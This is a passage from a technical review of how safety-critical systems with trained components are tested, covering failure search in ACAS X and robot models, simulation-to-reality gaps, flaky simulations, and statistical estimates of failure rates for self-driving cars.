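- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a bonus.
- If the run ends safely, it loses an amount equal to the miss distance, so a near miss scores better than a wide one.

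The program learns by Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree of possible sequences, returning most often to promising branches but occasionally trying neglected ones. It controls only the seeds of the simulator's random number generator, so it can replay any run exactly without access to the internals of the system under test.

The researchers applied the method to development versions of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. ACAS X is the designated successor to TCAS, which *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) describes as the current system. The rules in ACAS X come from an optimisation program, not a neural network, but the search treats the system as a black box and would work the same way on a trained component.

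A failure was an encounter in which two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found 18 failures in 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 in 100 encounters between three aircraft. Random simulation with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters. In one failure, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond, so the instruction to climb sent the aircraft that was by then lower towards the other.

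The most useful result came from encounters between three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages. They then got the same instruction, so they came closer together without separating vertically. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

Lee and colleagues also ran simulations of ACAS X and TCAS side by side to look for encounters in which only one system fails. In 2,700 encounters, ACAS X failed and TCAS succeeded in 28 of the reported runs, which came from only 10 starting positions. With the roles reversed, TCAS failed and ACAS X succeeded in 39 runs from 22 starting positions.

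### Robots driven by vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the apple", and outputs a robot's movements. Researchers usually measure such models by their success rate on a fixed or random set of simulated tasks. *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) searched for failures instead. Earlier tools, such as VLATest (2025), varied the lighting, camera angle, objects and instructions, but did not use the results to work out where failures were likely.

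Kanwal and colleagues tested four models on one simple task, picking up one of seven objects from a table. After each attempt, they trained a small model on the results so far to predict failure from the object, its position and its orientation. They used its predictions to choose the next scene, while favouring scenes that differed from earlier ones. They repeated each 200-attempt search 10 times.

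| Model | Failure rate, random scenes | Failure rate, varied scenes | Failure rate, best guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 60.0% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 65.3% |
| π₀ | 54.0% | 55.5% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.5% |

Choosing varied scenes without also predicting failures hardly helped. This fits Aghababaeyan and colleagues' finding that diverse images reveal more kinds of failure but not more failures in total.

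Kanwal and colleagues describe the result for GR00T-N1.6 as a drop in success from 64.4% to 34.7%. Success fell because the search chose harder scenes, not because the robot got worse, so the second number depends as much on the search as on the model. The guided search found 83% more failures than random testing on this model, but the share of table positions where failures occurred rose only from 78.2% to 83.0%. Most of the additional failures were therefore probably at positions where random testing had already found some.

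*VLAMotor* (2026) reports failure rates above 88% on every task in 1,200 tests of three models. One of the models, OpenVLA, failed almost every random test in the experiment by Kanwal and colleagues, so a high failure rate for that model is weak evidence that a search is effective.

Some failures reported in such experiments may not be real failures. Robot simulators use short hand-written programs to check whether a task succeeded. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined these programs for 142 tasks in three widely used benchmarks. A language model compared each task's instruction with the program's code and proposed situations where the two might not match. The researchers then recreated these situations in the simulator, and a second model judged the resulting images.

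They found 61 defects in 49 tasks. In 40 cases, the program accepted an unfinished task, for example when the robot had lifted a bottle but not shaken it as instructed. In the other 21, it rejected a correct result. One program required two bottles to end up in the centre of the table, although the instruction was only to pick them up. Correcting the defects changed the verdict on up to 9.1% of a model's attempts.

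Song and colleagues did not examine the simulator that Kanwal and colleagues used, but faulty success checks are especially risky for guided searches. If a check wrongly rejects correct results in one part of the table, the search will count them as failures and make more of its attempts there.

### Deciding which failures matter

Even when a failure is genuine, the system may not have been able to prevent it. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment. A search for the smallest distance will readily find such cases, because the car will hit a pedestrian who steps out right in front of it whatever the detector does.

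Testers can filter these cases by repeating the run with a perfect detector, which is easy in a simulator because it tracks every object's position. Suppose a car at 50 km/h hits a pedestrian who appears suddenly and stands still. If the pedestrian appeared 30 m ahead, the car would have stopped in time with a perfect detector, so the real detector caused the crash. At 15 m, the car would have crashed even with a perfect detector, because it needs half a second to apply the brakes. Brakes that worked instantly would have stopped it in 12 m, so faster brakes could have prevented this crash. At 10 m, no braking could have prevented it.

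This filter should not remove every unavoidable crash. At 10 m, immediate full braking would still reduce the speed at impact from 50 to 21 km/h, which could save the pedestrian's life. An attentive driver might also have avoided a crash that a perfect detector could not, by noticing a ball rolling into the road and slowing down before the child appeared.

Preventing a failure can also do more harm than good. ACAS X could prevent some of the collisions Lee and colleagues found by warning pilots earlier, but it would then warn them more often when there is no danger. According to the survey of air mobility, repeated false alerts have led crews to switch off the instructions. An emergency brake has the same problem, since preventing more collisions can mean more ghost braking, where the vehicle brakes when there is no danger.

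Another objection is that the failures are too improbable to matter. Adaptive stress testing partly addresses this by favoring likely disturbances, but its ranking depends on the accuracy of the probability model. Lee and colleagues judged some of the failures they found to be even rarer than the model predicted, because the simulation left out the early traffic alerts that pilots receive. The search also keeps each starting position fixed, and in one encounter it was unclear how the aircraft could have reached that position. With pedestrians, the model could easily underestimate the probability of a failure. A model based on adults who cross at a steady pace would rate a child who turns back as almost impossible.

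When a search finds no failure, it is hard to tell whether none exists or the search missed it. Lee and colleagues faced this problem with the 82 two-aircraft encounters in which they found no collision. Longer searches found more failures, so at least some of the empty results were due to lack of time. Formal verification can prove that no failure exists, but usually only for a simplified model of the system.

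When a search finds no failures, testers can estimate how likely it was to miss one by planting a fault, as in mutation testing. For the emergency brake, they could make the simulated detector miss pedestrians who walk at a certain speed within a certain range of distances, then run the search several times. If the search finds the planted fault in only three runs out of ten, a single run that finds nothing is weak evidence that the original brake has no similar fault.

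## Carrying test results from simulation to the physical system

A crash or a safe stop in a simulator is a prediction about what a physical car would do. Either prediction can be wrong, because the simulated camera, tyres and pedestrians only approximate real ones. Engineers use the term "reality gap" for the difference between what happens in a simulated test and what would happen physically.

### From equations to the public road

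Developers usually replace the simulated parts of a test with real ones in stages. The first four stages take their names from the part that joins the loop of sensing and acting. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, define all four, and Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, describe the first three as a way to balance cost, risk and accuracy. For the pedestrian brake, the full sequence could look like this:

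| Stage | What is real | A fault that earlier stages cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Nothing: the braking logic, the car and the road are all mathematical models | A braking rule that acts too late even with perfect detection |
| Software-in-the-loop | The finished code and the trained detector | A coding mistake, or a detector that loses the pedestrian halfway across the road |
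| Hardware-in-the-loop | The car's own computer, and sometimes its sensors | A computer that is too slow for the detector |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | The whole car, which drives on an empty track or a test rig while its software receives simulated images | Brakes that respond more slowly than the model assumed |
| Proving ground | The sensors, road and weather too, with a dummy as the pedestrian | Glare on the lens that hides the dummy |
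| Public road | Everything, including the people | A situation that nobody thought to stage |

Suppose the detector processes 10 images a second on the developers' computer but only 6 on the car's computer. Three consecutive detections then take 0.5 s instead of 0.3 s, and at 50 km/h the car travels 7 m in that time instead of 4 m. A hardware-in-the-loop test would reveal the delay before anyone drives the car. SMIRK has only reached the software-in-the-loop stage, so its results contain no evidence about a real computer, camera or brake.

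Because the names of the stages are imprecise, Lambertenghi and colleagues describe each test by which of six components are real and which are simulated: the road and weather, the other road users, the sensors, the car's estimate of its own position, the steering and brakes, and the computer with its driving software. A vehicle-in-the-loop test with computer-generated images uses a real car but provides no new information about whether the detector recognises real people.

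### False confidence and false alarms

A simulation test result can be wrong in two ways. False confidence, where the system passes in simulation but would fail physically, leaves a danger undiscovered. A false alarm, where the system fails in simulation but would pass physically, wastes engineers' time. It can also do harm if they make the brake more sensitive to fix a failure that doesn't exist, which increases ghost braking.

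At 50 km/h, the car in the earlier examples must detect the pedestrian at least 23 m away to stop in time. Suppose the detector first recognises a pedestrian at 26 m in the simulator, where the image is crisp, but at 22 m on a real road. The simulated car then stops in time, but the real one doesn't. At 30 km/h the car needs only 11 m, so both stop in time despite the same 4 m difference. Whether a test result can be trusted therefore depends on both the size of the reality gap and how close the test is to the border between passing and failing.

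Lambertenghi and colleagues examined 235 peer-reviewed studies published since 2018 and found that 76% try to reduce the gap between simulation and the physical system, for example with more realistic images, better sensor models or real equipment in the loop. The studies' measurements fall into four main families: the output of the sensors or perception software, how the system drives, how the vehicle moves, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies report measurements from more than one family, and three from all four.

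This makes it hard to tell whether greater realism leads to better verdicts. A team might make simulated fog look more like real fog and report a better image score without checking whether the brake now passes and fails the same tests in simulation and in reality. Of the studies, 107 compare sensor data or perception, but only eight report a pass/fail or disengagement rate. Even studies with several kinds of measurement may not have checked whether differences in the images led to differences in the verdict, and the mapping could not determine how many did.

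### The same tests on physical vehicles

The direct way to check simulation results is to repeat the tests physically. Fremont, Kim and colleagues did this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), using a full-size car that ran Baidu's Apollo software. They built a digital copy of a Californian test site and simulated a right turn at an intersection where a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted. They counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other, which happened in 2% of 1,294 simulations.

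The researchers then chose seven scenarios and repeated them on the track with a dummy on a motor-driven platform. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day for about 25 runs.

| Result in simulation | Scenarios | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe scenarios | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

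The verdicts agreed in 19 of the 23 track runs. Both simulated failures in the first row were real, because each scenario produced at least two unsafe runs on the track. The three safe runs occurred because the failures didn't happen every time. A team that ran each scenario once could easily have dismissed one of the failures as a false alarm. The last row is weak evidence of safety, because a scenario that fails 45% of the time would still pass all five runs about 5% of the time.

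In one of the unsafe runs, the car hit the dummy after Apollo failed to detect it for at least a second. Fremont and colleagues attribute four of the other five unsafe runs to planning, because the software kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking them. The fifth came from a wrong prediction of where the pedestrian would walk. Testing the detector alone would have missed most of these failures.

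They also simulated each of four track runs five more times, using the timings recorded on the track. The average distance between a track run and its simulations was 3.5 to 6.4 times the average distance between the simulations, so averaging repeated simulations would not have removed the gap. One visible difference was that the simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight slope correctly.

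In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) compared software-in-the-loop, vehicle-in-the-loop, mixed-reality and fully physical tests, using a small model car on indoor tracks. In the mixed-reality tests, the real car drives on the real track while a computer inserts virtual obstacles into its sensor data. They tested two driving systems. One was a neural network, trained on real recordings, that steers directly from camera images. The other used a depth sensor and hand-written rules to find obstacles, then planned a path around them. The table gives the number of runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left the road.

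| System and track | Physical | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, easy track | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, hard track | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, easy track | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, hard track | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
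| Depth sensor, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 |

Software-in-the-loop testing matched the physical result only in the three rows where nothing failed. In the others, it gave one false alarm and two cases of false confidence. The false alarm persisted when the real car ran on simulated images, which suggests the images caused it. To check the cause of the depth-sensor failures on the hard track, the researchers gave the planner the obstacles' true positions. The physical car then completed all eight runs, so the failures had come from perception, which the simulator had made too easy.

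The simulated car also moved differently. Its turning radius was about 0.98 m in both directions, while the real car's was 1.79 m to the left and 1.14 m to the right. A vehicle-in-the-loop test avoids this error because it uses the real car, but in this experiment the error mattered less than the difference in perception.

The contrast between 4 failures in 8 runs and 0 in 8 is only suggestive, because if four of 16 runs fail, chance alone would put all four in the same group of eight about 8% of the time. The success of mixed reality may also not carry over to an emergency brake. The camera network's images showed a real room with virtual obstacles, and much of what the network needed for steering was real. In a mixed-reality test of the brake, the pedestrian that the detector has to recognise would be virtual.

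### When simulators disagree

Repeating tests in a second simulator costs less than a day on a test track and can reveal results that depend on the first simulator's quirks. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) tested one pedestrian-detection system in two simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. It searched for dangerous scenarios in each simulator and then repeated them in the other. Of the 236 scenarios that were unsafe in Pro-SiVIC, 212 were also unsafe in PreScan. The detector often behaved differently when scenarios were moved from PreScan to Pro-SiVIC. It missed the pedestrian only in PreScan in 45 scenarios and only in Pro-SiVIC in 38.

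*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) builds on the idea that a verdict is more reliable if several simulators agree on it. Agreement is useful for deciding which failures to investigate first, but it is weaker evidence that a car is safe, because two simulators, like two detectors, can miss the same fault. If neither simulator models dirt on the lens, both will pass a braking system that fails when the lens is dirty. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that the reported benefits of combining simulators do not show that agreement between them predicts physical results.

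SimFusion, the search tool described earlier, combines a fast simulator with a detailed one for a different purpose, to find more failures in the same time. Before the search, Sorokin and colleagues ran a sample of scenarios in both simulators and trained a classifier on the results to predict when the two would agree. The search uses the fast simulator only if the classifier's score for agreement is above 0.8.

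The two simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for another, but nearly all the agreement was on scenarios that passed. Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios. When at least one reported a failure, both did less than 10% of the time.

On average across three driving scenarios, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as a search that used only the detailed simulator, and it needed 31% fewer detailed runs. These savings depend on reusing the classifier. For the emergency-braking scenario, collecting the classifier's training data took 7.4 hours, more than twice as long as one search. Including that time, spread over six searches, raised the average time per failure from 44 to 62 seconds, compared with about 142 seconds for the detailed simulator alone. With only one search, the average would have been about 152 seconds, no better than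 using the detailed simulator alone.

Sorokin and colleagues also took a sample of scenarios that SimFusion had passed using only the less detailed simulator and repeated them in the detailed one. In the braking scenario, 20% of them failed. SimFusion is therefore useful for finding failures, but its passes are poor evidence of safety. The researchers treated the detailed simulator's results as correct throughout, so their findings do not show how many of the failures would occur on a road.

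### Flaky simulations

A flaky test can pass or fail when repeated with nothing changed. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, call a test soft flaky if its score varies between runs and hard flaky if its verdict does. For example, if three runs of the same scenario bring the car within 3.0, 2.6 and 0.8 m of a pedestrian, and the minimum allowed distance is 1 m, the test is soft flaky because its score varies by 2.2 m. It is also hard flaky because only the third run fails.

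In a study of five test set-ups built on two widely used simulators, CARLA and BeamNG, between 4% and 68% of tests had scores that varied notably between runs, depending on the set-up, and between 1% and 74% had varying verdicts. In one CARLA example, the car avoided a cyclist in one run and hit the cyclist in another. In a second example, the car drove normally in one run, but in the next it veered off the road for no apparent reason, entered a parking lot and crashed into a building.

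When Amini and colleagues ran every test several times and kept the worst score, they found between 12 and 888 more failures than with one run each. The repeated runs took more computing time, which a team could have spent on new scenarios, so the comparison does not show that repeating tests is the best use of that time.

Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments*, found that 31.3% of benchmark scenarios were potentially flaky in CARLA, but none were in another simulator, MetaDrive. Sorokin and colleagues class MetaDrive as a simplified simulator. Because a simplified simulation can produce the same wrong result every time, MetaDrive's consistency doesn't show that it predicts behaviour on the road better than CARLA does.

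Some of the variation comes from the simulator and some from the system under test. Valle and colleagues trace variation to rounding in the physics calculations, the order in which parallel programs run, and delays in messages between them. They also describe a robot whose vision-language-action model turns random noise into movements, so the robot may act differently each time it sees the same scene. The physical robot will also vary in this way, so testers should keep this variation in their simulations. They should try to remove variation caused only by an overloaded test computer, because it is an artefact.

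The results of a physical test also vary from run to run. In one of Fremont and colleagues' track scenarios, the smallest distance between car and pedestrian ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m over five runs. Testers therefore need to compare how often a scenario fails in simulation and in reality, rather than the result of a single run in each.

### What a passing test means

For the time-to-collision code, one passing run settles a test case because the same input always gives the same answer. Now suppose that a simulated pedestrian scenario ends in a collision in 30% of runs. A single run passes 70% of the time. If the runs are independent, the calculation used earlier for test images also gives the number of runs $n$ needed for a 95% chance of at least one collision:

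$$1 - 0.7^n \geq 0.95 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.7} \approx 8.4$$

so the tester needs nine runs. A scenario that fails in 1% of runs needs 299. The runs must be able to differ. If the simulator starts from the same random seed and everything else is fixed, nine runs are one run repeated nine times.

Passing repeated runs of a scenario only puts an upper limit on how often it fails. For example, nine runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the scenario fails less than about 28% of the time.

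Engineers also have to treat failures differently. Software teams often rerun a failed test and accept it if it passes the second time, assuming the first failure was a glitch. Under this rule, a scenario with a 30% collision rate would be accepted 91% of the time. If the requirement is that the car never hits a pedestrian, one genuine collision in nine runs violates it, even if the other eight are safe. Engineers can reject the collision as an artefact only if they find a cause that could not occur in the physical car.

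Discarding flaky tests has a similar drawback. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of the test cases were flaky and that the researchers left them out of their data set. Excluding them gives cleaner data for training a model, but a safety tester who did the same would discard scenarios that sometimes end in failure.

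At 30 seconds a run, 1,000 scenarios take about eight hours to run once and 75 hours to run nine times. Testers can save time by stopping at the first genuine failure and by repeating mainly the scenarios with a small margin. If the car stops 15 m from the pedestrian and the distance usually varies by less than a metre, more runs are unlikely to change the verdict. Amini and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise flaky tests from a single run. For three set-ups, the classifiers reached F1 scores of 82% to 96%, where F1 combines the share of flaky tests found with the share of warnings that are correct.

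### Matching the simulator to the claim

A simulator can be good enough for one claim and useless for another, so it makes little sense to ask whether it is realistic in general. For the pedestrian brake, the choice might look like this:

- "The code keeps braking until the car has stopped." This depends on the logic, so a cheap simulator with perfect detection is enough.
- "The car stops within 19 m from 50 km/h on dry asphalt." This depends on the brakes and tyres, so engineers need measurements from the real car, but the quality of the simulated images is irrelevant.
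- "The detector recognises a pedestrian 23 m away at dusk." This depends on the camera and the light, so testers need real images, but the car does not have to brake.
- "The car does not hit a child who turns back halfway across." This depends on everything together, so testers need closed-loop simulations and track tests to check them.

To validate a simulator for the last claim, testers can run the same scenarios in simulation and on the track, repeating each one. They should choose scenarios that the developers did not use to adjust the simulator, including some close to the border between passing and failing, where a small error can change the verdict.

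Testers should report two kinds of error separately: scenarios that pass in simulation but fail on the physical system, and scenarios that fail in simulation but pass on the physical system. Suppose 30 of 40 scenarios pass in simulation and 10 fail. On the track, three of the 30 fail and four of the 10 pass. The results match in 33 scenarios, or about 83%, but the simulation missed three of the nine track failures, or a third.

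Existing assessment schemes include parts of this approach. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, guidelines from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any conclusion that goes beyond the conditions compared. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, also requires physical checks in its virtual-testing protocol, but the protocol permits idealised perception. Its simulated results can therefore support claims about how a car responds to a detected pedestrian, but not about whether it will detect one.

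Validation also applies only to the versions that testers compared. If the manufacturer fits a new camera, the measured braking distance still holds, but testers have to repeat the comparison for every claim that depends on the detector's input.

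## Estimating the failure rate from tests

Testers have to judge a trained component by its failure rate and state how confident they are in that rate. If a pedestrian detector's requirements allow some misses, one miss does not show that it is unacceptable, and a poor detector can easily pass a single test. Wiesbrock expects that testers can always find some counterexample, and notes that one wrong classification in 10,000 may be good enough.

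Suppose the emergency brake is allowed to fail at most once in 10,000 encounters. An encounter begins when a pedestrian steps into the car's path and ends when the car stops or hits them. Each encounter counts as one test, no matter how many images the detector processes.

### The rule of three

If the brake fails with probability $p$ in each encounter, and the encounters are independent, the chance that it passes $n$ tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Testers look for the failure rate at which this chance is only 5%:

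$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After $n$ tests without a failure, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $3/n$. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 tests without a failure.

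*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that in classical statistics, "95% confidence" in a bound on the failure rate means that if the rate were above the bound, a run without failures would have had a chance of at most 5%. It is easy to misread this as a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound. That statement requires an opinion about the rate before testing, which is where Bayesian methods start.

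The 30,000 encounters must also be representative of actual use and independent of one another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models dependent tests with two unknowns, the probability $p$ that a test fails and the probability $\lambda$ that a test fails if the one before it failed. Failures then come in clusters, and the chance of seeing none in $n$ tests is roughly $e^{-np(1-\lambda)}$. If $\lambda$ is 0.9, testers need ten times as many tests, or 300,000, to support the same claim.

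A good brake can easily fail a test plan that allows no failures. If it fails once in 20,000 encounters, it is twice as good as required, but it gets through 30,000 tests without a failure only about 22% of the time. To pass four times out of five, it would have to fail less than once in 130,000 encounters. Wiesbrock gives a formula for a fairer plan, which for small failure rates simplifies to

$$n \approx \left(\frac{a\sqrt{p} + b\sqrt{p_0}}{p_0 - p}\right)^2$$

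Here $p_0$ is the permitted failure rate, $p$ is the rate the developers expect, and $a$ and $b$ come from the normal distribution. The value of $a$ depends on the accepted chance of rejecting a system that is as good as expected, and $b$ depends on the accepted chance of passing a system whose failure rate is $p_0$. If these chances are 20% and 5%, $a$ is 0.84 and $b$ is 1.64. If $p$ is half of $p_0$, the formula then gives about 200,000 tests, and the brake passes if it fails in no more than 12 of them.

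### What one failure does to the bound

If one of the $n$ tests fails, the testers have to find the rate at which one failure or none would have a chance of only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx \frac{4.74}{p}$$

One failure in 30,000 tests therefore raises the bound from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 6,300. The table shows how many tests are needed to support the original claim after a given number of failures.

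| Failures | $n \times p$ | Tests needed for 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.51 | 105,100 |
| 10 | 16.96 | 169,600 |

Testers have to decide in advance how many tests to run and how many failures to allow. Suppose they plan 30,000 tests with no failures allowed, see one failure, and extend the run to 47,400 tests with one failure allowed. A brake that fails on average once in 10,000 encounters then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%. Each further extension raises it again.

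The table also assumes that nobody changes the brake after a failure. If engineers retrain the detector to remove the weakness, the earlier test results apply only to the old version.

### Limits older than trained components

Butler and Finelli made the classic case against this kind of testing in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A common target for the most critical aircraft functions is one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340 years with a thousand computers running day and night. Butler and Finelli found that models that extrapolate from past improvement don't remove the need for this much testing. Neither does running several versions of a program, since Knight and Leveson's experiment had shown that versions don't fail independently.

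Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian reasoning in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If engineers have no other information about a program that has run for $t$ hours without failing, the probability that it survives another $s$ hours is

$$\frac{t}{t+s}$$

so it has only an even chance of surviving as long again. For a 99% chance of getting through the next 1,000 hours, it needs 99,000 failure-free hours behind it.

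*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) applies the classical calculation to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. The calculation therefore requires three divided by that rate, or 275 million miles, without a fatality. A hundred cars driving at 25 mph around the clock would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. Crashes in general are far more frequent than deaths, so measuring their rate takes far fewer miles. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses Kalra and Paddock's figures for comparison.

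The road target is also much less demanding than the aircraft target. At 25 mph, 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles is about one fatality in 3.7 million hours, or about 270 times the rate permitted in the aircraft example. A large fleet can drive the distance needed to test the road target, but no realistic test programme can reach the three billion hours needed for the aircraft target.

This arithmetic is the same for hand-written and trained software. Hand-written braking software would need the same 30,000 encounters, from the same representative sample, and would lose the evidence in the same way if a programmer rewrote it. But engineers have less other evidence to add for trained components. Hand-written code can be supported by inspections, proofs and a careful development process, whereas Zhao and colleagues observe that engineers still can't prove a learned design correct. Failures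 are also normal for trained components. Earlier statistical methods for systems such as nuclear protection software assumed a test record with no failures, and Zhao and colleagues had to extend them because self-driving cars sometimes crash.

### Starting from evidence gathered before the test

Bayesian inference lets testers combine road tests with what they already have reason to believe. They express that belief as a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and update it with the test results. When there are few or no failures, the estimate depends heavily on the prior, and engineers rarely have grounds for a complete prior. They may be able to defend a single statement, such as "we are 90% confident that the brake meets its design goal".

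Zhao and colleagues' version of conservative Bayesian inference uses only such a statement. Let $\epsilon$ be the design goal, $\theta$ the prior confidence that the system meets it, and $p$ the limit the testers want to demonstrate. Many priors fit these facts, and the method picks the one that gives the least favourable answer. If no test fails, this prior puts probability $\theta$ on a rate of exactly $\epsilon$ and the rest on a rate just above $p$. After $n$ passes, the confidence that the rate is within the limit is

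$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

Setting this to 95% gives

$$n \approx \frac{\ln 19 - \ln\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}}{p - \epsilon}$$

Suppose the brake's design goal is one failure in a million encounters. If testers are 90% confident before testing that the brake meets this goal, they need about 7,500 failure-free tests, instead of 30,000, to demonstrate a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000. If they are only 10% confident, they need about 52,000. Prior confidence reduces the number of tests only when it is above roughly 50%. For road fatalities, with a design goal of a hundredth of human drivers' fatality rate, Zhao and colleagues calculate 69 million miles for strong prior confidence and 476 million for weak, compared with RAND's 275 million.

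The savings shrink quickly after a failure. In another example from Zhao and colleagues, the limit is 4.12 fatalities per billion miles. With 90% prior confidence and no fatalities, the formula above gives about 190 million miles. With one fatality, they find that the required distance is 3.88 billion miles, more than three times the distance given by the table's factor of 4.74.

This happens because, under the most pessimistic prior, a car that meets its goal is now practically perfect, with one fatality in $10^{15}$ miles, the lowest rate considered possible. A fatality is then extremely unlikely unless the car misses that goal. Raising the lowest possible rate to one in $10^{12}$ would reduce the required distance to about 2.2 billion miles, so the result depends on a number that nobody can measure.

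The prior confidence also needs support, and Zhao and colleagues suggest getting it from a simple safety subsystem that has no trained component and that engineers can verify by conventional means. For the pedestrian brake, this might be a separate radar-only brake that acts when the camera misses a pedestrian. Zhao and colleagues say the general problem of justifying strong enough prior beliefs for self-driving cars is unsolved.

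### Testing more where failures are likely

Testers can also get more information from each test by testing difficult conditions more often than they occur in use and correcting for the difference afterwards. Suppose the brake fails once in 100,000 encounters by day and once in 1,000 at night, and 10% of encounters happen at night. The overall rate is about 1.1 in 10,000. A sample that mirrors actual use spends 90% of its tests on daytime encounters, in which the brake almost never fails. If testers instead run about half of the tests at night and weight the two measured failure rates by how often each condition occurs in use, they need only a third as many tests for an equally precise estimate. This assumes that they know the operational profile, which here is the share of encounters that happen by day and at night. If 20% of encounters happen at night instead of the assumed 10%, the true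 failure rate is almost twice their estimate.

Importance sampling applies the same correction to individual tests. If $f(x)$ is the probability of situation $x$ in actual use and $g(x)$ its probability in the test, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{failed tests } i} \frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}$$

For example, suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 turns back halfway across the road. The testers make half of their 1,000 simulated pedestrians do so, and the car hits 100 of them. Each collision counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of a failure, so the estimated failure rate is 0.02/1,000, or 1 in 50,000 crossings. If the testers had simulated 1,000 crossings at the real-world rate, probably no pedestrian would have turned back.

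In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained simulated drivers on recorded traffic to make dangerous manoeuvres when these would be most informative and to behave normally the rest of the time. They tested a real car on test tracks with virtual traffic around it, and report that the method reduced the necessary testing by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

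Such figures apply only to the kinds of failure that the testers chose to make frequent. In the example, the other 500 pedestrians crossed normally. If the car hit none of them, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate in normal crossings, far above 1 in 10,000. If it hit one, that collision would count as two failures and raise the estimate a hundredfold. A detector that overlooks a certain type of coat fails in ordinary crossings, so making dangerous manoeuvres more common does little to reveal the fault. The method also depends on correct values of $f(x)$ and on a simulator whose collisions correspond to physical ones.

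### Counting near misses instead of collisions

Near misses are much more frequent than collisions, so testers can measure their rate with fewer tests. If the car comes within 1 m of the pedestrian in 30 of 10,000 encounters, and one such near miss in 100 ends in a collision, the collision rate is about 1 in 33,000. But the testers need evidence for the 100 to 1 ratio, which may differ between types of failure. A brake that reacts slightly late produces many near misses for each collision. A car that fails to detect the pedestrian may hit them without a series of near misses beforehand.

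Companies that test self-driving cars in California also have to report disengagements, in which the human driver takes over. Zhao and colleagues analysed 528 disengagements from 51 months of Waymo's road tests, using models that extrapolate the trend. Their best estimate for the end of the period was a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. They consider this estimate useful for planning tests but warn against treating it as a measure of safety. A company can reduce disengagements by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, and drivers who trust an improved system may fail to take over when they should.

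### Road records of driverless cars

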